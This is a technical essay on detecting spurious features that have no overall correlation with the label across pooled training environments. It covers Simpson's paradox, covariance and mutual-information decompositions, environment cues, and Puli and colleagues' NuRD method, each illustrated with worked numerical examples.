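# Detecting spurious features that have no overall correlation with the label

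## Spurious features, environments and the habit of checking correlation

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph. Developers usually build one by collecting examples marked with their correct class, called the *label*, and running a training procedure that finds whatever patterns in the inputs predict it. Some of these patterns hold wherever people later use the classifier, but others rely on a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the label in only some of the data.

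*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can do well on such a collection by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example with 10,000 images from the Internet, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Ordinary testing does not reveal the fault, because the test images come from the same collection and background colour works on them too. The classifier makes errors once it is installed on a farm where both animals appear against the same background.

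Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) documented a real case of the cow on the beach in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow at the seaside omitted "cow" and included "water" and "beach". The researchers then measured the effect with camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that stay in one place, so that each location has its own background. A classifier trained on ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine others. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. The second rate was still more than double the first, so scenery may not be the only thing that differs between locations.

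### Terms

A *feature* is any property of an input that a model could use to predict the label, such as the colour of a background or the word "never" in a sentence. A *core feature* has a relation to the label that the designer wants the model to use and expects to hold in other data. For telling cows from camels, Fan and colleagues choose the shape of the animal's back. A *spurious feature*, such as background colour, helps predict the label in some data, but its relation to the label does not hold in general.

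An *environment* is a part of the data collected under particular conditions, such as at one hospital or one camera location. "Group" means the same thing unless noted otherwise. *Pooled data* are all the environments merged, with no record of which example came from where. Pooling is normal practice. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of its popular successor MNIST shuffled it to give the training and test sets similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also discarded the information about which patterns stay the same from writer to writer.

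Training on pooled data usually means *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks the model f with the lowest average error over all N examples:

(1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The sum has no term for the environment. If using background colour lowers the average error on the pooled photographs, ERM favours a model that uses it.

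A feature S and a label Y are *marginally independent* if knowing S alone, in the pooled data, gives no information about Y: P(Y = y | S = s) = P(Y = y) for every y and s. For example, whether a photograph's file number is odd or even should be marginally independent of the label "cow". Two quantities are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one gives no information about the other. In an example from *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), the range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a person who already knows the phase learns little about the brightness from the tide. Neither kind of independence implies the other.

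### Screening features by their correlation with the label

Because ERM picks up correlations with the label, an obvious precaution is to look for them first. This usually means listing candidate features, computing each one's correlation with the label over the whole dataset, and treating only those that correlate as possibly spurious. The dataset's makers then add or remove examples until those features no longer correlate with the label.

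Some researchers build this check into the definition. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation as any pair of a label y and an attribute value a for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). *DDB* (2025), a method for balancing image data, uses the same kind of inequality to identify spurious features.

Ravuru and Srivastava have automated the correlation check for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small test that returns true or false. For every pattern and label, their software fills in a two-by-two table (pattern present or absent, this label or another) and applies Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least that lopsided. The software keeps a pattern if the association is significant, if its odds ratio is above a set minimum, and if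 both results recur on held-out data. For example, in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with "contradiction". This means that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word is present.

A correlation in the data does not prove that a trained model uses it, and Ravuru and Srivastava test for use separately, by editing a pattern out of a text and checking whether the model's prediction changes. But they run this test only on patterns that have passed the statistical filter, so they never test a pattern that has no association with the label in the pooled table.

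In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) describe two ways to balance a dataset, though they doubt that balancing can remove every spurious correlation. One is to add examples. The makers of VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images, paired each question and image with a second image for which the same question has a different answer, which makes it harder to guess the answer from the question alone. The other is to filter examples out. The makers of SWAG, a language dataset, ran an adversarial model over their examples and dropped the ones it solved easily.

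### The strongest version of the criterion

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label, so *all* correlations between one input feature and the label are spurious. For two-valued features and labels, this requires p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They call a task that meets this requirement a competency problem. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, restates the requirement as marginal independence between each feature and the label.

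Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. The word is correlated with praise in real reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be negated or used sarcastically, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues concede that a system built only to sort reviews may as well exploit the correlation, but they want data without it to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

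They also explain why such correlations are so common. Suppose a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced source and, whenever feature i appears with label 0, discards the example with probability rᵢ. Among the examples with the feature, all those with label 1 remain, but only a fraction 1 − rᵢ of those with label 0 do, so label 1's share becomes 1/(2 − rᵢ). This share is one half when there is no bias (rᵢ = 0), two thirds at rᵢ = 0.5, and one at rᵢ = 1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share but makes its deviation from one half easier to detect.

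The test that follows from this compares the observed share p̂ of a label, among n occurrences of a word, with the share p₀ that the word would have if it carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels, so p₀ is one third. They corrected for testing 28,000 words at once. At their threshold, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artifact, while about 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. Earlier screens ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, with an arbitrary cut-off for rare words, so they missed frequent words that are only slightly correlated with a label, such as "for" and "to".

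Those slight correlations seem to affect models. For each label, the researchers took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and fed them one at a time to a model trained on SNLI. The high-z words raised the model's probability for the label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, relative to the low-z words. As the researchers acknowledge, single-word inputs are unnatural, so the figures may not apply to words in context.

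This is decent evidence for suspecting features that correlate with the label, but it isn't evidence that uncorrelated features are harmless. Gardner and colleagues don't claim otherwise; they hold that the information in a text lies in the interactions between features. Still, anyone who builds a dataset to meet their criterion will stop working on a feature once its share reaches p₀.

A feature can reach p₀ because its correlations with the label in different parts of a dataset cancel out. For example, people who write examples for a dataset have personal habits, and one writer may tend to use a certain word in contradictions while another avoids it there. Gardner and colleagues model each annotator's examples as a slice of the dataset with its own rejection probabilities. If the annotators' habits are unrelated, the correlations tend to cancel as the number of annotators grows, which they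 count as a reduction in bias. However, the correlation within each annotator's slice does not weaken.

### Not causal, or not stable

"Spurious" has two meanings in this literature. The older one, from statistics, is *not causal*. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) use this meaning, calling a feature spurious if it predicts the label "without being causally related to it". The other meaning is *not stable*. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) likewise say these correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift.

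Often one feature is spurious in both senses. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token which technicians place on the patient before taking a chest X-ray. The token does not cause pneumonia, and its position differs from hospital to hospital. But a feature can also be spurious in only one sense. Moonlight is correlated with the tides, and the correlation is steady enough that a model could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well, but it is not causal, since changing the tide would not brighten the night. Conversely, the word "amazing" does express approval, but Schwartz and Stanovsky note that it can still mislead a model.

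Machine-learning researchers mostly care about stability. Of the 287 papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang classified, 44% appealed to whether a correlation generalises to unseen data, and 4% to causation. From here on, "spurious" means unstable, except where the causal sense is specified.

A feature is stable or unstable only relative to some range of environments, because no correlation survives every conceivable change in the data. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which range they mean. For the cow classifier, the range might be any place where a person could plausibly photograph a cow.

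### A running example

Suppose two environments, A and B, have 1,000 examples each. The label is binary, and each value covers half of the examples in each environment. There are also two binary features. The *agreement rate* of a feature is the share of examples in which its value matches the label.

The core feature C has an agreement rate of 75% in both environments. The spurious feature S has an agreement rate of 90% in A and 10% in B. An *inconsistency* is a change like this one, across environments, in how a feature relates to the label. Each rate is the same for both values of the label. Within each environment, C and S are conditionally independent given the label, so once the label is known, the value of C gives no information about the value of S. Multiplying the two rates by the number of examples therefore gives the counts. In A, for instance, both features match the label in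 0.75 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 675 examples.

| | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and S both match the label | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Only C matches | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Only S matches | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Neither matches | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Agreement rate of C | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement rate of S | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The numbers in the running example resemble those of Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues made by colouring handwritten digits. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while its colour agrees 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. Colour is still strongly correlated with the label when the training data are pooled, so a correlation screen would catch it. In the running example, the correlation reverses within the training data.

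Among the 1,000 pooled examples with each label, S takes each of its two values 500 times. S is therefore marginally independent of the label, with a correlation of zero and an odds ratio of 1. The odds ratio of C is 9. Anyone who screened features by rote for correlation with the label would suspect C, the core feature, and clear S, the spurious one.

Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, plants features like S in the artificial data he uses to train a rule-writing model. Each planted feature agrees with the label 30% of the time in one half of the examples and 70% in the other. He then shuffles the examples to hide the boundary between the halves. Phua concludes that simple selection by correlation cannot tell these features from the causal ones. S also agrees with the label in exactly half of the 2,000 pooled examples.

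## Why zero overall correlation does not hide the feature

The agreement rates of the spurious feature S in the running example come from these counts. S and the label Y are each 1 or 0.

| | A: Y = 1 | A: Y = 0 | B: Y = 1 | B: Y = 0 | Pooled: Y = 1 | Pooled: Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 500 | 500 |
| S = 0 | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 500 | 500 |

The odds ratio is 81 in A and 1/81 in B. Replacing S with a coin toss would give the same pooled table on average, but it would also put about 250 in every cell of A and of B. S therefore looks like a coin toss only when the environment labels are ignored.

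### The zero depends on the mix

The pooled correlation is zero because A and B supply equal numbers of examples. If a share w of the data comes from A, the pooled agreement rate is

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

This equals 50% only when w is one half. With 1,500 examples from A and 500 from B, the rate is 70% and the pooled odds ratio is about 5.4, so an ordinary correlation screen would catch S. The relationship between S and the label within each environment has not changed.

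Opposite relations can cancel out even when the environments do not mirror each other. If one hospital has an agreement rate of 90% and four others of the same size each have 40%, the average is still 50%, because the weak opposite relation at the four hospitals offsets the strong one at the first.

Exact cancellation would be rare if chance alone set the mix, but people can cause it by balancing a dataset on its pooled correlations. In the dataset with 1,500 examples from A, S matches the label in 1,400 of the 2,000 examples. To bring the match rate to 50%, a developer might delete 800 of the matching examples at random, leaving 600 that match and 600 that don't. The match rate then falls from 90% to about 79% in A, and from 10% to about 5% in B. S now passes the screen, but the odds of a match in A are still 81 times the odds in B, because random deletion multiplies the odds by the same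 factor, 3/7, in both environments.

### Two ways for the covariance to vanish

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high together, and for two-valued quantities it is zero exactly when they are independent. Pooled covariance splits into a part from within the environments and a part from between them:

Cov(S, Y) = Σ wₑ Covₑ(S, Y) + Σ wₑ (S̄ₑ − S̄)(Ȳₑ − Ȳ)

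Here wₑ is the share of the data from environment e, Covₑ is the covariance inside it, S̄ₑ and Ȳₑ are its means, and S̄ and Ȳ are the pooled means. The within-environment sum averages the covariances inside each environment. The between-environment sum is the covariance of the environment means.

This is a textbook identity. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) proves it while studying map data that agencies release as averages over zones. The proof splits each example's deviation from the pooled mean into its deviation from its own environment's mean plus that mean's deviation from the pooled mean. Multiplying the feature's deviation by the label's then gives four products. The two mixed products average to zero because deviations from an environment's own mean sum to zero within that environment.

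In the running example, the covariance between the feature and the label is +0.20 in A and −0.20 in B, so the within-environment sum is zero. The feature and the label both have a mean of 0.5 in each environment, so the between-environment sum is also zero.

The pooled covariance can also be zero when S correlates with Y in the same direction in every environment. If that correlation is positive, for example, the within-environment sum is positive, and a negative between-environment sum of the same size cancels it. This requires both the feature and Y = 1 to be more common in some environments than in others. If Y = 1 is equally common in every environment, every Ȳₑ equals Ȳ and the between-environment sum is zero.

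Suppose the label balance is the same in every environment. If a two-valued feature has no correlation with a two-valued label in the pooled data, but predicts the label in one environment, then it must predict the label in the opposite direction in another.

### Why the lost information reappears

Covariance can miss a relation when a feature has more than two values. If the label is 1 for middling values of a feature and 0 for low and high ones, the covariance can be zero even though the feature determines the label. *Mutual information*, I(Y;S), is the average number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when S and Y are independent, so it detects the relations that covariance misses. I(Y;S|E), where E is the environment, is the same quantity computed within each environment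 and then averaged.

The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to add up what S and E together reveal about Y. One can learn S first and then E, or E first and then S:

I(Y;S,E) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;E|S)

I(Y;S,E) = I(Y;E) + I(Y;S|E)

The totals must be equal, so

I(Y;E|S) = I(Y;E) + I(Y;S|E) − I(Y;S)

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) names these terms. I(Y;E) is *label shift*, which is positive if label proportions differ between environments. I(Y;S|E) is *conditional informativeness*, or how well S predicts the label within environments. I(Y;S) is informativeness in the pooled data, which a correlation screen is meant to detect. The term on the left, I(Y;E|S), is *concept shift*, or how much information the environment adds about the label once S is known. It is zero exactly when P(Y|S) is the same in every environment.

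Suppose S is independent of Y in the pooled data but predicts Y in at least one environment. Then I(Y;S) is zero and I(Y;S|E) is positive. Label shift cannot be negative, so concept shift is at least I(Y;S|E). Concept shift is therefore positive, which means that P(Y|S) must differ between environments.

The same conclusion follows without information theory. If P(Y|S) were the same in every environment, the pooled data would have that same P(Y|S), since pooling only mixes the environments. Because S and Y are independent in the pooled data, P(Y|S) would then not depend on S in any environment. This contradicts the assumption that S predicts the label in one of them.

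The table gives the terms in bits for S, for S when A supplies three quarters of the data, and for the core feature C.

| | S, equal mix | S, 1,500 from A and 500 from B | C, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information within environments | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Information in the pooled data | 0 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Concept shift | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0 |

In the equal mix, all 0.53 bits of information that S carries about the label within the environments appear as concept shift, meaning that the relationship between S and the label is inconsistent between environments. Knowing S alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label, while knowing both S and the environment leaves 0.47 bits. In the unequal mix, part of the information appears as correlation in the pooled data and the rest as concept shift. For C, all of the information appears as correlation in the pooled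 data.

Because label shift is never negative, I(Y;S|E) cannot exceed the sum of I(Y;S) and I(Y;E|S). So a feature that predicts the label within any labelled environment must be detectable in the pooled data, in the comparison of environments, or both. With enough data, a developer who runs both checks will detect it, though pooled information alone does not distinguish a core feature from a spurious one.

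Comparing only the feature frequencies, or only the label frequencies, would not reveal S, because environments A and B are alike in both. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) splits the total change in the data into *covariate shift*, a change in how often each feature value occurs, and *concept shift*, a change in how the features relate to the label. S takes the value 1 in half of the examples in both environments, so it has no covariate shift, and there is no label shift either. As Federici and colleagues point out, a feature can have the same distribution in every environment and still relate differently to the label.

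*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) proves that when a single predictor is used in all environments, its average error relative to their true label probabilities, measured in bits, is at least as large as the concept shift. For S alone, the best such predictor gives both labels a probability of one half, and its error is exactly 0.53 bits.

### A change of level or a change of direction

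The proof shows that P(Y|S) changes between environments, but this does not yet make S unreliable. P(Y|S) also changes if one environment simply has more positive labels than another, whatever the value of S. This can produce a pooled correlation of zero for a feature that works the same way everywhere:

| | Group 1: Y = 1 | Group 1: Y = 0 | Group 2: Y = 1 | Group 2: Y = 0 | Pooled: Y = 1 | Pooled: Y = 0 |
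|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| S = 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The odds ratio between S and the label is (50 × 50)/(90 × 10) = 2.78 in both groups. The share of examples with label 1 is 19 percentage points higher when S = 1 than when S = 0, rising from 17% to 36% in group 1 and from 64% to 83% in group 2. When the two groups are pooled, each combination of S and label has 100 examples, so the overall correlation is zero.

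S and the label are uncorrelated overall because S = 1 is common in group 1 (70% of examples), where label 1 is rare (30%), and rare in group 2, where label 1 is common. The covariance is +0.04 within each group and −0.04 between groups, which cancel. Concept shift is 0.15 bits, of which 0.12 come from label shift and 0.03 from the information S gives about the label within the groups. A positive concept shift therefore does not by itself show that a feature is spurious.

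Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. In Edward Simpson's 1951 example of 52 patients, half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones. But among men, about 61% of treated patients recovered, compared with 57% of untreated ones, and among women the rates were 44% and 40%. The odds ratio is 1.2 for both sexes.

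In *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, Nickerson and Brown (2019) call Simpson's case the weak form of the paradox, because pooling the data removes the association rather than reversing it. They illustrate the strong form with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded less often than the other treatment overall (78% against 83%), but more often for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%).

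S in the running example fits neither form. Its association with the label is positive in one subgroup and negative in another, which the formal definition adopted in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) does not allow.

In the Simpson table, a linear regression of the label on S alone gives S a slope of zero, but adding the group as a second input raises the slope to 0.19, the 19 points found inside each group. Nickerson and Brown show that the weak form of the paradox is the same as *classical suppression*, in which a predictor with no correlation with the outcome gains a non-zero weight once a related predictor enters the model. In the running example, however, adding the environment leaves the slope of S at zero. To give S opposite slopes in A and B, the regression also needs the product of S and the environment as an input.

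The two cases need different remedies, so it matters which one an analyst has found. Reddy and colleagues simulated environments in which an outcome rises with an input X within each environment, but a hidden factor shifts the outcome's level between environments. A linear regression on X alone gave a negative relation, and three training methods designed for shifting data gave similar results. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, recovered the positive relation. So when the level shifts between environments, a model may need both the feature and information about the environment. In the running example, information about the environment would also help, but only where the model has already learned which way S points.

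Changes of level are probably common. Reddy and colleagues estimated label shift in eight real tabular datasets, including ones on hospital readmission and income, and found it significantly above zero in all of them. Full reversals seem to be rarer. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) generated random probabilities for three two-valued variables and found a reversal in about 4.3% of cases. Two other standard ways of drawing the probabilities give 1.7% and 2.7%, and all three figures are a poor guide to datasets that people have deliberately balanced.

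### Comparing direction and strength

For an analyst who wants to ignore changes of level, the agreement rate is a poor measure to compare if the label balance varies. In the Simpson table it is 50% in both groups, so it does not show that S predicts the label. The agreement rate works in the running example because each label makes up half of every environment.

The odds ratio is safer because it does not change when a whole row or column of a table is multiplied by a constant. The two groups in the Simpson table differ only by such multiplications, so their odds ratios are equal. In the running example, the groups' odds ratios are 81 and 1/81.

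*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses correlations instead. For each feature, the paper takes the range, which is the highest correlation with the label in any environment minus the lowest, and uses the median range over all features to gauge how diverse the environments are. S has correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, so its range is 1.6. The range is zero for C and for the feature in the Simpson table, whose correlation is 0.19 in both groups.

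Whether a relation is equally strong in two environments can depend on which of these measures is used. With an odds ratio of 2.78, a feature that raises the share of positive labels from 17% to 36% in one environment would raise it from 1% to only about 2.7% in another. The odds ratio is the same in both, but the difference shrinks from 19 points to less than two. Which measure defines "the same relation" depends on what the designer expects to stay fixed, and the data alone can't determine that. A change of direction is easier to interpret because all the usual measures of association have the same sign.

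It is also better to compare environments with each other than with the pooled data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pooled odds ratio can lie outside the range of the groups' odds ratios even when the feature is equally common in every group. A gap between one environment's odds ratio and the pooled one therefore does not prove that the odds ratios differ between environments.

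A feature can look spurious even if its correlation with the label doesn't reverse between datasets. In a variation on the cow and camel example, Fan and colleagues imagine two datasets in which 60% and 90% of the camels stand on sand. Sand would presumably still be correlated with camels after pooling, but the difference between the datasets suggests that the background is spurious. The same comparison exposes S, which the pooled data give no reason to suspect because its overall correlation with the label is zero.

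### What the comparison needs

The argument works only with environment labels that separate the conditions under which the feature behaves differently. Suppose someone recorded only the day each example arrived, and half of each day's examples came from A and half from B. S would then agree with the label 50% of the time every day, so comparing days would not show that S is spurious. When environment labels are missing, we need methods that look for the groups in the data.

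The group labels must also come from how people gathered the data, not from S and Y themselves. Otherwise, anyone could put the examples where a feature matches Y in one group and the rest in another. Even the parity of a photograph's file number would then match Y 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other. Huang proves a related result about averages over map zones. If two quantities are not exactly linearly related and the area can be divided finely enough, a person who draws three or more zones after seeing the data can give the zone averages any correlation from −1 to +1.

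The grouping also should not be a consequence of the feature. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan discuss a classic example that compares the yields of dark and light varieties of a plant, with the plants grouped into tall and short. If the variety affects height and height affects yield, comparing only plants of similar height removes part of the variety's real effect, so the pooled table is the better one to use. Grouping by hospital or camera location usually avoids this problem, because the feature did not determine where the example came from.

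Even good labels may not identify what causes a change. If every hospital uses its own model of scanner, splitting the data by hospital and splitting it by scanner give identical tables. Yang and colleagues treat two Simpson's paradoxes as redundant when they arise from such matching splits or from other kinds of overlap. Redundant cases made up between 20% and 48% of the paradoxes in the real datasets they searched. Either split exposes S, but the tables cannot show whether the hospital or the scanner causes the change.

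Finally, someone must be able to name or measure the feature. The counts for S require a recorded value of S for each example. For photographs, a person or a program must first mark the background as grass or sand. Zhou and colleagues also compute their range on features that a network has learned. These features don't have to be named in advance, but each one still needs a numerical value for every example. The analyst also needs a statistical test to tell a real difference from chance, because two finite samples will almost never have exactly the same odds ratio.

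## When a feature with no overall correlation still harms a model

Comparing environments exposes the spurious feature S in the running example, but the comparison may not be worth making. If S carries no information about the label in the pooled data, ordinary training may ignore it.

In the simplest case, where a model's only inputs are S and the core feature C, changing S does not change the best prediction. When C = 1 and S = 1, both features match the label if it is 1, and neither matches if it is 0. The pooled table has 750 examples where both features match, and half of them, 375, have label 1. Another 125 examples have C = 1, S = 1 and label 0, so label 1 has a share of 375/500, or 75%. When C = 1 and S = 0, there are 375 examples with label 1, where only C matches, and 125 with label 0, where only S matches, so the share is again 75%.

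The general reason is that the pooled probabilities factor:

P(C, S | Y) = Σ wₑ P(C | Y) P(S | Y, e) = P(C | Y) P(S | Y)

This holds because C and S are conditionally independent given the label within each environment, and C relates to the label in the same way in both. P(S | Y) is one half for either label, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C). With enough data, ERM finds a model that follows C and is right 75% of the time in A, in B and in any new environment where C agrees with the label at the same rate.

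The cancellation fails if C also varies between environments. Suppose C has an agreement rate of 85% in A and 65% in B. Its pooled rate is still 75%, and S is still independent of the label in the pooled data. But C is now right in 72% of the examples where C and S agree and in 80% of those where they disagree, so the best predictor uses S to set its confidence. S is harmless when it adds no information about the label beyond the model's other inputs, and screening features one at a time doesn't test for that.

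### Reading the environment from the input

An *environment cue* is anything in the input that lets a model identify the environment an example came from. Such cues are common in medical images. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that hospitals' procedures leave X-rays with subtle traces that neural networks easily learn, and that a scanner can alter the whole image.

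If the running example includes a perfect cue, a model can learn to follow S in A and predict the opposite in B. The table gives the accuracy of this rule and two simpler ones.

| Rule | A | B | New environment where S is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow C | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow S | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Follow S in A, reverse it in B | 90% | 90% | 50% |

ERM selects the last rule because it has the lowest average error on the pooled data. Testing on held-out examples from A and B would support that choice, since the rule is right 90% of the time there too. A correlation screen would not detect the problem either. The cue is independent of the label because each label makes up half of both environments, and S is also independent of the label. The cue and S predict the label only when combined.

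Giving the model access to C as well would not make it much safer. In A, the odds that S is right are 9 to 1, and the odds that C is right are 3 to 1. When they disagree, S is right 75% of the time, so the best predictor always makes the same decision as the cue rule. C affects only its confidence, which rises to 96% when the two agree. In a new environment that looks like A but where S is random, this predictor is right half the time and often confident when wrong. Its log loss, the average −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label, is 1.42 bits. Log loss would be 1 bit if the predictor gave both labels a probability of one half, and 0.81 bits if it used C alone.

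The cue does not have to be perfect. If the model identifies the environment correctly with probability q, the cue rule is right with probability

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

This exceeds the 75% for C once q is above about 81%. The rule can also do worse than chance. If hospital B buys the type of scanner that the model uses to recognize hospital A, the model will follow S at B when it should reverse it, and will be right 10% of the time.

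The cue rule works equally well in A and B, which is a problem for training methods that look for relations that stay the same across environments. Puli and colleagues note that when the environments' inputs do not overlap, a model can divide the inputs by environment and learn a separate function for each.

### Inputs that mix the label with the nuisance

A model can also use an unstable feature without any environment cue, if the inputs contain the feature only in combination with the label. Puli and colleagues call a variable whose relation to the label changes, such as the background of a photograph, a *nuisance*. They give an example in which the label y is a number:

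- y is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The nuisance z has mean ay and variance 0.5.
- The input x₁ has mean y − z and variance 1.5.
- The input x₂ has mean y + z and variance 0.5.

The model sees x₁ and x₂ but not z. The number a differs between environments and sets the relation between nuisance and label. The covariance of x₁ with y is 1 − a, and that of x₂ with y is 1 + a. Both are positive when a = 0. At a = −2, they are 3 and −1, so x₂ has reversed direction. (Puli and colleagues' text names x₁ here, but x₁ reverses only when a is above 1.)

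An obvious precaution is to train on data in which z is independent of y, which corresponds to a = 0. The best prediction of y is then

(6x₁ + 10x₂)/23

The model gives x₂ more weight because x₂ is less noisy. Since x₁ and x₂ contain the nuisance z with opposite signs, equal weights would cancel z, but unequal weights leave some of it in the prediction. Apart from noise, the prediction equals (16y + 4z)/23, so it rises with z even though z carries no information about y in the training data. The unequal weights still lower the training error because they reduce the error from noise by more than the remaining z adds.

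The sum x₁ + x₂ equals 2y plus noise and does not contain z. The best prediction from the sum is (x₁ + x₂)/3 for every value of a. The table compares the average squared errors of the two predictors. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| a | Separate weights, fitted at a = 0 | Sum only |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The predictor with separate weights is slightly better on the training data and better still at a = 2, but at a = −4 it is worse than guessing. It does worse than a predictor that ignores the inputs, judged by the probability given to the true y, when a is above about 5.6 or below about −2.1. Puli and colleagues give limits of 5 and −1, calculated without the noise that x₁ and x₂ share through z.

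Pooling data from opposite environments doesn't remove the problem. If half the data have a = 1 and half have a = −1, then z and y are uncorrelated overall, much like S and the label in the running example. The best linear predictor has weights of 0.30 on x₁ and 0.38 on x₂, so it still depends on z.

### Puli and colleagues' remedy

The remedy starts by testing whether the nuisance z still has influence. At a = 0, predicting y from x₁ and x₂ gives an error of 0.30, and adding z reduces it to 0.27. This would be impossible if the predictor had already removed z's influence. When only x₁ + x₂ is known, z adds no information about y. Puli and colleagues therefore require that, in data where the nuisance and label are independent, they remain conditionally independent given the *representation* r(x), a summary of the inputs.

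Under this condition, predictions from r(x) depend only on how common each label is and on the distribution of r(x) given the label and the nuisance. Puli and colleagues assume that neither changes between environments. They prove that in every such environment, these predictions do at least as well as predictions that ignore the inputs, and that the most informative representation meeting the condition does best among those that meet it.

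The NuRD method has two steps. It first makes the nuisance independent of the label, either by generating new examples or by weighting each existing example by p(y)/p(y | z), so that rare combinations of label and nuisance count for more. It then trains a representation to predict the label, with a penalty for any dependence between the nuisance and the label and representation taken together. A second model, trained alongside the representation, estimates that dependence. NuRD needs the nuisance values only during training.

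Puli and colleagues tested it on data where the nuisance pointed to the correct label about 90% of the time in training and to the wrong one about 90% of the time in the test:

- On coloured handwritten digits, ordinary training was right 10% of the time and the reweighting version of NuRD 75%, the most that the digit's shape allows.
- For telling waterbirds from landbirds, with the border of the photograph as the nuisance, the figures were 66% and 83%. A model trained on birds with evenly mixed backgrounds reached 90%.
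- For detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two collections, they were 37% and 61%. Puli and colleagues consider both too low for clinical use.

These experiments support the remedy, but a correlation screen would have detected the nuisance in all of them. In the running example, S is already independent of the label, so the first step of NuRD would give every example the same weight and change nothing.

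The second step would not necessarily stop the cue rule either. Let T be the cue rule's prediction, which equals S in A and the opposite of S in B. T matches the label 90% of the time whether S is 0 or 1, so once T is known, S gives no further information about the label. T therefore passes the test if the developer names only S as the nuisance. T fails if the developer names S and the cue together, because T can no longer predict the label once that pair is made independent of it. The guarantee therefore depends on naming everything whose relation to the label may change.

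### When the mix of environments changes

S is uncorrelated with the label only when environments A and B are mixed equally, and the mix may change after a developer has checked the data. A model that ignores S entirely is unaffected, since it is right 75% of the time in both environments. The change can harm models that use S indirectly and models that the developer retrains.

The linear predictor for the pooled environments with a = 1 and a = −1 is a case of indirect use. Its average squared error is 0.26 in the first environment and 0.37 in the second. With equal numbers of examples from each, the average is 0.32, slightly better than the 0.33 for the sum x₁ + x₂. If more than about 63% of the examples the predictor is used on come from the second environment, the sum has the lower error, even though nothing has changed within either environment.

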